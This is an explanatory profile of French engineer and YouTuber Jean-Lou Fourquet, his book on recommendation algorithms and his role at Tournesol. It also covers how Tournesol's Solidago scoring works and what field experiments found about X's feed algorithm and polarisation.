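# Jean-Lou Fourquet: French engineer, YouTuber and critic of recommendation algorithms

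## Who is Jean-Lou Fourquet, and how did an engineer become a commentator on algorithms?

Jean-Lou Fourquet is a French engineer who became a video maker, teacher and public speaker. His subject is recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or posts each user of a platform sees, and in what order. He runs the French-language YouTube channel Après la bière ("after the beer") and wrote *La dictature des algorithmes* (2024) with the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang. He is also president of the association behind Tournesol, a non-profit platform that recommends videos based on contributors' considered judgements.

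In most of this work, Fourquet explains to people with no technical training how platforms compete for their attention and what users might do about it.

### How ranking by engagement works

YouTube holds far more videos than anyone could look through, so a recommendation algorithm chooses the handful that fit on a phone screen. La Vie des idées (2021), a French online review, defines a recommendation system as one that offers users objects based on the objects' properties, the users' past consumption, or both. On a music service, the first method suggests more slow piano pieces to someone who listens to them. The second finds listeners with a similar history and suggests music they have played that this person hasn't.

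Neither method determines what counts as a good recommendation. La Vie des idées points out that if the aim were only to match known tastes, the best choice would be a song the listener already likes. A streaming company that did this would soon bore its customers, so to keep them it has to help them discover music without straying too far from what they enjoy.

So the platform needs some measure of success, and most large platforms rely heavily on engagement: the measurable reactions of users, such as clicks, viewing time, likes and shares. The software predicts how a given user will react to each candidate video, turns the predictions into a score and sorts by the score. In simplified form:

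score = (a × chance of a click) + (b × expected minutes of viewing) + (c × chance of a share) + …

The platform's engineers decide what goes into the sum and how much weight each part gets. After each recommendation, the system records what the user did and uses that record in its next prediction.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a ranking depends on its weights. Suppose the software must choose between two videos for one free slot. For a calm explainer, it predicts a 5% chance of a click and eight minutes of viewing if the user clicks. For a video with an alarming title, it predicts a 12% chance of a click but only two minutes of viewing, because people leave when they find that the title oversold the contents. A ranking by clicks puts the alarming video first. A ranking by expected viewing time puts the explainer first, with 0.4 minutes against 0.24. But if the maker of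 the alarming video learns to hold people for four minutes, its expected viewing time rises to 0.48 minutes and it ranks first by that measure too. Neither calculation includes accuracy or whether the viewer will be glad the next day to have watched.

YouTube has faced a version of this problem. Google explains in *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* (2021) that clicks are a useful sign of interest, but that it learned in 2011 not to treat them as sufficient. By 2021, YouTube's system was learning from more than 80 billion pieces of information a day, which Google calls signals. They include clicks, viewing time, shares, likes, dislikes and survey answers. A fair account of the system should mention the surveys, because they ask viewers for an opinion, while the other signals mostly record behaviour. Google says it uses all these signals to find out what satisfies viewers, but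 an outsider cannot tell from the list how much a survey answer counts compared with an extra ten minutes of viewing.

Google argued in the same text that transparency is harder than it looks, because a list of formulas would not be enough to explain a system that changes constantly. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act nevertheless requires platforms to explain how their recommendation algorithms work, including the important parameters and the reasons for a ranking, according to Tim Faverjon's *Comment les algorithmes de recommandation apprennent et utilisent les préférences politiques des utilisateurs*.

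All this measurement has a commercial purpose, because people who stay longer on a platform funded by advertising see more advertisements. Writers on the subject call this the attention economy. In 2004, before YouTube existed, Patrick Le Lay, then head of the television channel TF1, gave the idea a slogan that is well known in France when he said that TF1 sold Coca-Cola "available human brain time". The phrase appears in the publisher's description of Fourquet's book and in the publicity for one of his talks.

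Others besides Fourquet explain these matters to French readers, among them the sociologist Dominique Boullier, who holds a university post. A review in La Vie des idées (2026) credits Boullier's work with making clear to a French-speaking public how recommendation algorithms tend to standardise tastes and how platforms capture attention to make money from it. Boullier set out only to update a 2019 textbook but found that events had overtaken it, including Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and the arrival of ChatGPT.

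### Training and early career

The fullest short biography of Fourquet is in the podcaster Julien Devaureix's notes to *La bataille des flux* (2026), a two-part interview on Sismique. It lists his roles, mostly without dates. Neither these notes nor the publicity for Fourquet's talks includes any mention of engineering, a school or an employer. They also omit the year his channel, Après la bière, began, its first subjects, its audience size and the titles of its videos. It is therefore unclear how an engineer came to comment on algorithms, and whether the channel began with that subject or turned to it later.

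The publisher advertises Fourquet's book with Lê Nguyên Hoang as a work of scientific expertise and good teaching, and the documented research expertise is Hoang's. SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang* lists a degree from the École Polytechnique, a doctorate from Polytechnique Montréal, a postdoctoral post at MIT, and then research on the security of AI algorithms at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Hoang also has his own YouTube channel, Science4All, which had more than 200,000 subscribers at the time of that profile.

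The record of Fourquet's career begins with three years as a columnist for Arrêt sur images, a French media criticism website, where he wrote about the attention economy, the subject of his later talks. Sismique gives the duration but not the dates, so the column may have come before the book or run alongside it.

The first firm date in Fourquet's biography is 21 March 2024, when the Paris publisher Tallandier released *La dictature des algorithmes*, a 368-page paperback he co-wrote. Hosts and organisers have used the book to introduce him ever since, and every notice of a 2026 appearance mentions it.

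Fourquet also co-founded Lyfe Catalyst, which Sismique describes as an entrepreneurial initiative serving the "digital transition". It is unclear from this description what the venture sells or to whom.

### Après la bière

By 2026 Fourquet was using the channel and lectures to teach and popularise the workings of the attention economy. Devaureix adds that much of the work is practical. In articles and videos, Fourquet offers people tools for taking back control of their digital lives, and he says he needs them too.

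This gives his work two sides, which fit together less neatly than the biography implies. When he advises people on their personal habits, he treats the problem as one that viewers can act on immediately. As president of Tournesol, an association that promotes democratic governance of algorithms, he treats it as a matter of who controls the ranking, which self-discipline cannot change. The two approaches are compatible, since someone can turn off notifications and still want different rules for platforms, but success in changing habits would not be evidence of progress on governance.

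### Work in 2026

Devaureix recorded the Sismique interview on 9 February 2026 and released it on 31 March in two parts, which together run nearly two hours. He introduced it as a return to basics on how algorithms select and order information, following an episode with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.

Fourquet was due to speak on 17 June 2026 at the Université populaire in Belval, in southern Luxembourg, at an evening event organised by the information centre CITIM. Supermiro's *AI versus democracy* announced the event and introduced him as a trainer and the maker of Après la bière. Supermiro's *The Attention War with Jean-Lou Fourquet* (2026) is almost certainly a second notice of the same talk, since it has the same date, starting time and venue and nearly the same text.

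According to the announcement, public debate focuses on the most prominent AI and neglects the kind that has for years chosen what information people see on LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, and citizens then vote based on what that software has shown them. On this view, Fourquet did not need to change subject when AI became fashionable, because recommendation algorithms were already AI. The wording may be CITIM's rather than Fourquet's, but it matches the book, whose publisher also calls these systems artificial intelligences.

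Luxembourg City's *Enseigner en 2026* announced another talk by Fourquet, a free session on whether teaching had become an impossible job. According to the announcement, the "war for attention" weakens concentration and encourages apathy, with the worst effects on the young, whose brains are still developing. The organisers wrote that studies agree about the damage, but they didn't name any. Fourquet was to suggest ways of reviving the taste for learning and of getting used to the frustration that intellectual effort requires. The organisers also promised a defence of solidarity, restraint and slowness against the cult of immediacy.

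## What is Tournesol, and what is Fourquet's part in it?

Fourquet is president of Tournesol, an association that runs a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos two at a time and say which one deserves a wider audience. Software turns their answers into a score for each video, and the site recommends those that score well. Extensions for Chrome and Firefox show Tournesol's scores and suggestions to people using YouTube. The comparisons are deliberate statements of what contributors would recommend to others, unlike clicks.

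Hoang, Fourquet's co-author, co-founded Tournesol, according to Waag's *Science4All*, an undated guide to Hoang's videos. Hoang was at EPFL when he and 15 colleagues set out the project's purpose. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) argued that recommendation algorithms learn from whatever people do online, so anyone who can fake enough behaviour can steer them. They concluded that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, so they wanted to build the largest and most trustworthy collection of human judgements ever made.

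They wanted to use the collection for more than recommending videos. They hoped it would eventually help train language models, and they let anyone download and reuse the public part. They also wanted to help journalists, teachers and public health officials, who had long filtered information for society, do so as fast as the platforms that had taken over the job.

### Fourquet's part

Other people developed the scoring method. Hoang is an author of the 2021 paper and three later papers on the method (2023, 2024 and 2025), none of which list Fourquet as an author.

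Fourquet's documented role at Tournesol is president. The Sismique notes do not give the dates he joined or took office, or describe his duties. It is unclear whether he also makes videos for Tournesol or recruits contributors.

Fourquet's book with Hoang came out in March 2024, when Tournesol had been online for almost three years, so it does not show when he joined. In its description of the book, the publisher says it is urgent to design more democratic algorithms, which is Tournesol's cause, but does not mention Tournesol.

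### From a comparison to a score

Tournesol asks contributors to compare videos because scores given to single videos are hard to interpret. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues gave the example of a mathematics video reviewed only by very strict people, which might score lower for reliability than a video on another subject with lenient reviewers. Someone who compares two videos can apply the same strictness to both. The main question is which video the contributor would recommend more widely. In 2021 the site also had nine optional questions, on qualities such as reliability, clarity and entertainment.

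Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, set out the six calculations that have produced Tournesol's scores since September 2023, along with the settings in use. The calculations begin with trust, because one person can open any number of accounts. A contributor who confirms an email address at an institution such as the World Health Organization starts with a trust score of 1, the maximum. An address from a provider such as Proton Mail earns nothing by itself, since anyone can create dozens. People without an institutional address can still gain trust if other contributors vouch for them:

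trust passed to each person = 0.8 × voucher's trust ÷ (5 + number of people vouched for)

A fully trusted contributor who vouches for one person passes on 0.13 in trust. A contributor who vouches for ten passes on about 0.05 to each, or 0.53 in total. Vouching for more real people therefore takes little trust from those already vouched for, while vouching for a thousand invented ones would still pass on less than 0.8 in total. Even if the invented accounts vouch for one another, the contributor's vouches can add at most four times the contributor's own trust to the whole network.

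Solidago then uses trust to calculate each contributor's voting right, separately for each video. Contributors had asked that people without trust should have some say too, so Solidago also gives them a voting right, within a limit. The total voting weight it adds beyond what trust justifies cannot exceed 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who has compared the video. If ten fully trusted people and 100 fake accounts have publicly compared a video, the limit is 3, so each fake account gets a voting right of 0.03, and together they count as much as three trusted people. Contributors may keep a judgement private, for instance if they fear an employer's reaction, but it then carries half the weight, because outsiders cannot audit it.

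Solidago also has to work out what each contributor thinks of each video. Contributors answer on a scale from −10 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives an answer *r* between −1 and 1, and a positive *r* can stand for a preference for video A over video B. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, supplied the formula that links this answer to *d*, the contributor's score for A minus the same person's score for B:

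probability of answer *r* is proportional to e^(*r* × *d*)

If *d* is zero, the model treats every answer as equally likely. As *d* grows, answers in favour of A become more likely, and the average answer is:

average *r* = (e^*d* + e^−*d*) ÷ (e^*d* − e^−*d*) − 1/*d*

A score difference of 1 gives an average answer of 0.31, or about three of the ten notches on the side of the scale that favours A. A difference of 2 gives 0.54, and a difference of 5 gives 0.80. Solidago works backwards from a contributor's answers to find the scores that best explain them. It also pulls the scores slightly towards zero, which matters most where there are few answers.

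This formula fixed a weakness in Tournesol's original one, which treated "these two are equally good" as if the contributor had not answered. Fageot and colleagues also proved that a video's score always rises when a contributor changes an answer in its favour, and that a single mistaken click has only a limited effect.

Two people can agree about videos but produce very different numbers. In the 2021 data, one contributor kept the slider near the middle, while the account le_science4all, evidently named after Hoang's channel, gave more extreme answers. Solidago puts contributors on one scale by comparing their scores for videos they have both judged. Its reference group is the 100 most active contributors with a trust score of at least 0.1.

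Tournesol then sets the zero point so that about 15% of the rated videos fall below it, assuming that these are worse than a random YouTube video. Contributors mostly choose good videos to compare, so a middling video on Tournesol is probably better than a middling one on YouTube. The people who run the system chose the percentage, and it affects every score on the site.

### Combining the scores

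Suppose four contributors give a video 2, 3, 3 and 4, and an attacker gives it −100. The mean falls from 3 to −17.6. The median, the middle value when the scores are in order, stays at 3. The attacker gains nothing by giving an extreme score, since a score of 1 would have had the same effect on the median as −100.

Tournesol's aggregation builds on this idea but is not a plain median. It weights each score by the contributor's voting right and gives less influence to scores based on little evidence. It also pulls the result towards zero, so that one full voting right can move it by at most 0.1. If the five people in the example all have full voting rights and their scores are certain, a median with this pull comes to 0.3 instead of 3, because the four honest contributors raise it by 0.4 and the attacker lowers it by 0.1. Reaching 3 would take 30 contributors who all gave the video a 3. A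 few enthusiasts therefore cannot push an obscure video to the top, even if they are right about it.

Tournesol aims for the 20th percentile of users' scores rather than the median, so a video does well only if users with most of the voting weight rate it highly. Hoang and colleagues chose this setting to favour videos that nearly everyone finds good over videos that half the community loves and the other half detests. They compare it to Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users vote on which corrections to display under posts.

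For display, Solidago squeezes each result *x* into the range from −100 to 100:

displayed score = 100*x* ÷ √(1 + *x*²)

A result of 0.3 appears as 29, and a result of 3 as 95.

### How much data Tournesol has

By September 2024, according to Hoang and colleagues, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons covering more than 35,000 videos. That is an average of about 19 comparisons per user and, since each comparison involves two videos, about 11 per video, some of them by the same person. The typical numbers were probably lower, because in 2021 a few contributors supplied most of the ratings and the majority supplied very few.

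There is less evidence that the scores are good than that the system runs. Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated users whose true preferences they knew, including hostile users who scored everything the opposite way. The calculated scores came closer to the true ones as the share of trustworthy users rose. Strict limits on each person's influence protected the scores better, but looser limits were more accurate when most users were honest. On the real platform, the team could not check the scores against known true preferences. They had not surveyed users about the change to Solidago, and reported only that several active users saw a significant improvement in how the platform interpreted their answers.

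### Who votes, and who sets the rules

In 2021 Hoang and colleagues at Tournesol expected young, male, technically minded people to be over-represented among its contributors, and proposed giving more voting weight to members of under-represented groups. In the 2024 paper, voting rights depend on trust, on whether someone has compared the video and on whether they did so publicly. There is no correction for age, sex or background, so the proposal had still not been implemented at that point.

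The project's more developed answer to the shortage of comparisons is to estimate scores for videos that nobody has compared, which the 2023 formula sets to zero. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, showed how to do this using other videos on the same channel. They proved that a comparison in a video's favour still cannot lower its score, a guarantee that many systems for learning preferences lack, including those used to train language models. In simulations with 20 items, information about channels greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. This would let Tournesol score many more videos, but the scores would still reflect the tastes of its existing contributors.

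Solidago's designers worked hardest on preventing coordinated voting, and its defences against fake accounts look strong in theory. Real people who agree to vote as a bloc are harder to stop, because each of them is legitimately trusted. Hoang and colleagues conceded in 2021 that no algorithm can protect against a majority of malicious contributors. Favouring consensus also makes some attacks easier. If a video's overall score is set one fifth of the way up its contributors' scores, a bloc with a little more than a fifth of the voting weight can turn a good video's score negative, while promoting a video everyone else dislikes would take about four fifths. Tournesol is therefore much better protected against organised attempts to promote a video than to bury one, which matters for videos that criticise a government or a company.

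Tournesol is meant to let its contributors decide what is worth recommending, under rules anyone can inspect. The code is open, outsiders can download the public comparisons, and users can change how much each quality counts in their own recommendations. But contributors' votes do not settle everything. In 2021 the project maintained its list of trusted email domains by hand, and somebody had to choose the 15% and the one fifth. Hoang and colleagues also thought it desirable to give experts more voting weight on subjects such as vaccination and climate change. That might well make the scores more accurate, but someone would have to decide who counts as an expert. The voting rights described in the 2024 paper do not take expertise into account.

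The philosopher Anne Alombert, a member of France's national digital council (Conseil national du numérique), instead proposes having many recommenders. In her March 2024 note for the council, *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (Alombert, 2024), she cites Tournesol as practical proof that recommendation can rest on citizens' judgements of quality instead of view counts. She does not mention Fourquet. She describes contributors assessing a video's clarity, its reliability and even its makers' credentials, which makes the system sound more structured than it was in 2021, when the site asked by default only whether a video should be widely recommended.

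Alombert imagines newspapers, universities, political parties and groups of amateurs each running a recommender with its own stated criteria. Users would choose among them as readers choose between the conservative *Le Figaro* and the communist-leaning *L'Humanité*, and could switch or use several. It would then matter less who contributes to Tournesol, because nobody would have to rely on those contributors alone. The large platforms would have to let outside recommenders in, though, and Alombert does not expect them to do so voluntarily. She wants the law to require it, much as regulators once made France Télécom open its copper telephone lines to competitors.

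## What does Fourquet argue about algorithms, AI and democracy?

Fourquet's main argument, made with Hoang, is that recommendation algorithms have damaged democracy because companies and authoritarian states control them, and that citizens can still take control. Field experiments support part of this. On X, the ranking of posts changed some people's political opinions, but researchers have found little or no effect on how much people dislike their political opponents.

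### The argument of *La dictature des algorithmes*

According to the publisher's summary, Hoang and Fourquet argue that for about a decade, sophisticated AIs have controlled people's attention by choosing, every second, which messages, images and videos they will look at. These systems' only objective is to capture as much of people's time, and make as much money from it, as possible. The summary presents the consequences as well established: isolation, compulsive use of social media, worse mental health, mass online harassment, political polarisation, information warfare and calls to hatred.

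The authors also argue that multinational companies or authoritarian states control the algorithms, which have seriously weakened democracies and human rights. They propose designing more democratic algorithms, which they consider urgent and still possible. Tournesol is a practical attempt at one. The publisher promises concrete examples, but its summary gives none and doesn't say what rules a democratic algorithm would follow or who would enforce them.

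Software now clearly chooses much of what people see online, but it is too strong to say that it has only one objective. YouTube, for instance, uses viewers' answers to satisfaction surveys as well as viewing time. A company might well do that because satisfied viewers come back, so the motive can still be profit.

The list of harms needs the most evidence. Some, such as polarisation, could plausibly come from the order in which a platform shows posts. Others, such as harassment campaigns, could arise without a recommendation algorithm, since people can organise them in a group chat. To blame the ranking for a harm, researchers have to show that a different ranking would have reduced it, which is harder than showing that heavy users of social media are worse off.

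One can also argue for democratic control without claiming harm. Someone might object to a handful of companies deciding what billions of people see even if the effect on opinions were tiny, much as people object to one owner buying up a country's newspapers. No field experiment could refute that objection. But the publisher's summary relies on harm, describing the algorithms as dangerous for humanity. The phrase refers to software that had already been running for years when the book came out, not to future AI.

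The summary attributes the whole argument to Fourquet and Hoang jointly, so their contributions can't be separated. The book's reception is poorly documented, with little evidence of whether specialists found it convincing.

### After the book

Devaureix (2026) built his podcast interview with Fourquet on similar reasoning. He writes in his notes that information shapes people's perceptions, then their opinions and finally their collective decisions. It is never neutral, because someone or something always filters and ranks it. People long did this, but algorithms now do most of it. Devaureix wanted to know how this change affects public debate, who controls the flow of information, and whether another way of organising it would suit democracy better.

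These are the interviewer's words, and his notes don't summarize Fourquet's answers. They are better evidence of what the two men planned to discuss than of what Fourquet thinks. The same is true of the publicity for Fourquet's talks in Luxembourg.

Fourquet has no recorded position on chatbots and other generative AI, or on whether advanced AI could escape human control. His presidency of Tournesol shows that he supports a volunteer-run alternative to the platforms' rankings, but it is unclear whether he, like Alombert, also wants the law to make platforms open up to outside recommenders.

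### Does ranking change opinions?

Researchers can test one link in this reasoning directly by changing what people see and then asking them what they think. X made this unusually easy in 2023 because users could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The default "For you" tab used an algorithm that reordered posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow.

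For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American X users through the polling company YouGov that summer. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They did not need X's cooperation, so the company had no say in the design. In all, 4,965 people completed the experiment.

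About three quarters of the participants (3,759) already used the algorithmic feed, and the other 1,206 used the chronological one. The team switched some people in each group to the other feed, to measure the effect of turning the algorithm on or off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
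|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the changes in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second was. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions on policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, with a margin of error from the 52nd to the 58th.

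This is a small change for one person, but a platform can apply it to millions. It could matter in a close election if the changes in opinion carried over into votes. There was no sign of this in the experiment, because participants did not change which party they identified with.

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. People who were new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, and such accounts stay in a user's feed after the algorithm is switched off. This helps to explain why switching it on had an effect and switching it off had none. It also helps to explain an earlier result that had seemed to suggest that algorithms were not to blame. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found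 no effect on their political attitudes. Those users had already spent years with the algorithm, so its influence may have outlasted the change.

The experiment's most important group, people on the chronological feed, had turned down X's default, so they may not react to the algorithm as most users do. All participants were American, and X may differ from other platforms. Nearly 15% of participants did not report sticking to their assigned feed most of the time. The published effects include these people, so the effect of actually using the algorithm was probably somewhat larger.

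Even so, of the experiments described here, this one best supports Hoang and Fourquet's argument, because a private company's ranking changed what people thought about a war and a criminal investigation. It is less clear that anyone at the company intended this. A study of Twitter's first algorithmic feed, introduced in 2016, found that it favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the platform. Hoang and Fourquet would object even to an unintended slant, since their complaint is that the public has no control over the ranking.

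The result complicates advice about personal habits, the other half of Fourquet's work. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still follows the accounts that the algorithm led them to. Seven weeks without the algorithm made no measurable difference to people's opinions, so anyone hoping to undo its influence would probably also have to review the accounts they follow.

### Can a different ranking reduce hostility?

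Political scientists use the term affective polarisation for dislike of the other side, as distinct from disagreement with it. They usually measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer" and subtracting one rating from the other. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation, which counts against the claim that the platform's ranking polarises people.

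But comparing an algorithm with no algorithm doesn't show what a better algorithm could do. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first 30 to 50 items of their feed to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts before the participants saw them. A control group kept the platform's own ranking. The analysis covered 9,386 people.

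Two of the alternatives only changed the order of posts and comments. One moved up those that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and the other also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted the average supporter of either party would find valuable and interesting. The last added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

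Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. That gap had grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the new rankings undid roughly two and a half years of growth. On a broader index of affective polarisation in the same experiment, which includes questions about social distance, the improvement was only 0.027 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. A reader who saw only one of these figures would get a misleading idea of how much the rankings achieved.

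Stray and colleagues had chosen ten outcomes in advance and found significant changes in three: polarisation, time spent on the platforms, and people's experience of using them, which became slightly worse. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

The results for time spent bear on the book's claim that profit and the public good conflict. If less divisive feeds always drove users away, companies would have a strong reason to refuse them, and only a change of control would help. In the experiment, active use fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that such rankings need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. The X result supports this conclusion. The Facebook and Reddit results support it less well, although a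 company could probably tolerate such small losses.

The fourth ranking, which favoured posts with appeal to both parties, is the closest to Tournesol's preference for videos that nearly everyone rates highly. Only two rankings significantly reduced polarisation by themselves, and the fourth was not among them. One of the two moved insults down and constructive posts up, and the other added news. This result does not support Tournesol's approach, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the fourth ranking started late and used a language model to predict what people would value, while Tournesol asks people.

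The polarisation result warrants some caution. Only 3,739 of the more than 17,000 people who installed the extension answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that one group dropped out more than another. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. But an earlier experiment had a similar result. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down in people's X feeds for ten days and found that polarisation fell by 2.1 degrees.

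*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to the mechanism that worries Hoang and Fourquet, in which people's clicks change a ranking that then influences what they click next. In a controlled experiment, a ranking that both rewarded engagement and adapted to each user increased audience polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. This is compatible with the finding that X's algorithm left affective polarisation unchanged, because affective polarisation is dislike of the other party, which is a different outcome.

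The field experiments all change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same, which limits what they can show for a book about whole democracies. If engagement ranking has led politicians and video makers to be angrier, the control group sees their angrier posts too, and comparing the groups will miss the effect. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform adopting their rankings for everyone would reduce polarisation by more than they measured, partly because people who make posts would have different incentives. That is plausible, but no experiment has tested it. The claim that algorithms have gravely weakened democracy therefore goes well beyond what these experiments can establish.

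The evidence for the claim about mental health is weaker. Neither the X experiment nor the five alternative rankings had a detectable effect on well-being. But Gauthier and colleagues cite substantial evidence that internet access and social media have important negative effects, so something other than the ranking may cause the harm. LabCMO (2026), in a French-language research synthesis for journalists and teachers, argues that a platform's protocols, interfaces and sharing features shape how information circulates, far beyond the effect of algorithms alone. If so, a democratic ranking might leave much of the harm in place if the rest of the platform stayed the same.

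### How passive are users?

There is little evidence for filter bubbles, in which software gives people more and more of what they already like until they rarely see anything else. Critics of recommendation algorithms often use the idea, but according to Gauthier and colleagues, studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little sign of such bubbles.

The sociologist Samuel Coavoux told CREST, the Paris research centre where he works, that platforms increasingly appear to offer a little more diversity than life offline. He and Abel Aussant used survey data to compare similar people who did and didn't use digital platforms, and found that users enjoyed slightly more genres of film and music. In data from a platform, he found that an algorithm picked slightly more varied music than people chose for themselves. Coavoux also disputes the idea that algorithms take away listeners' freedom.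 Radio stations chose music for listeners long before algorithms did, and he argues that people usually know they are handing over the choice, and do it because they are busy with something else or don't want to search an enormous catalogue.

This is good evidence about music and films, but applying it to politics would take further work. Someone who listens to both jazz and metal may still get all their news from one political side. A feed can also influence people without narrowing what they see. On X, the algorithm added posts from accounts that users did not follow, and the users' opinions still changed. The publisher's summary of *La dictature des algorithmes* doesn't mention filter bubbles, so evidence against them doesn't affect most of the book's argument.

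Research on young people in Brussels more directly challenges the view of users as captives. Stassart (2023), in *Quand les jeunes instrumentalisent les algorithmes des réseaux sociaux*, reported on a four-year project in which two Belgian universities held interviews and group discussions with people aged 15 to 25. Most knew that algorithms selected the posts they saw, even if they didn't understand the details, and many had found ways to influence the selection. Some kept several accounts or regularly unsubscribed from channels. To see more of a subject, others liked and shared everything about it or played the same YouTube video several times. Thibault Philippette, one of the project's leaders, concluded that the filter bubble was weaker than the theory implied.

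Interviews can show that young people try to steer their feeds, but not how well it works. These users have some influence over what they see, but they exert it through engagement. Letting a video run on repeat, for example, also gives the company the viewing time it wants, and the company can change the rules whenever it likes. Hoang and Fourquet could accept all of this and still object to who sets the rules. There is no documented reply from either of them to this research or to the two large experiments.

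The same project also produced a result that fits their argument less well. The researchers built a news site, Alveho, with articles from the Belgian broadcaster RTBF and tools that let readers adjust the recommendation algorithm. They asked 23 master's students in information and communication to visit it once a day for a month. The students knew more than most people about such algorithms, yet they hardly used the tools. Arnaud Claes, one of the site's developers, told Stassart that nearly all of them had felt unqualified to use the tools, and that the interface was unlike anything they were used to.

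Twenty-three students on an unfamiliar website are too few to show how the public would behave. But democratic control of algorithms depends on people being willing to exercise it, and Tournesol takes more effort than Alveho did, because contributors have to watch and compare videos. In response, the Belgian researchers called for more public education about how these algorithms work, and Fourquet spends much of his time providing it.
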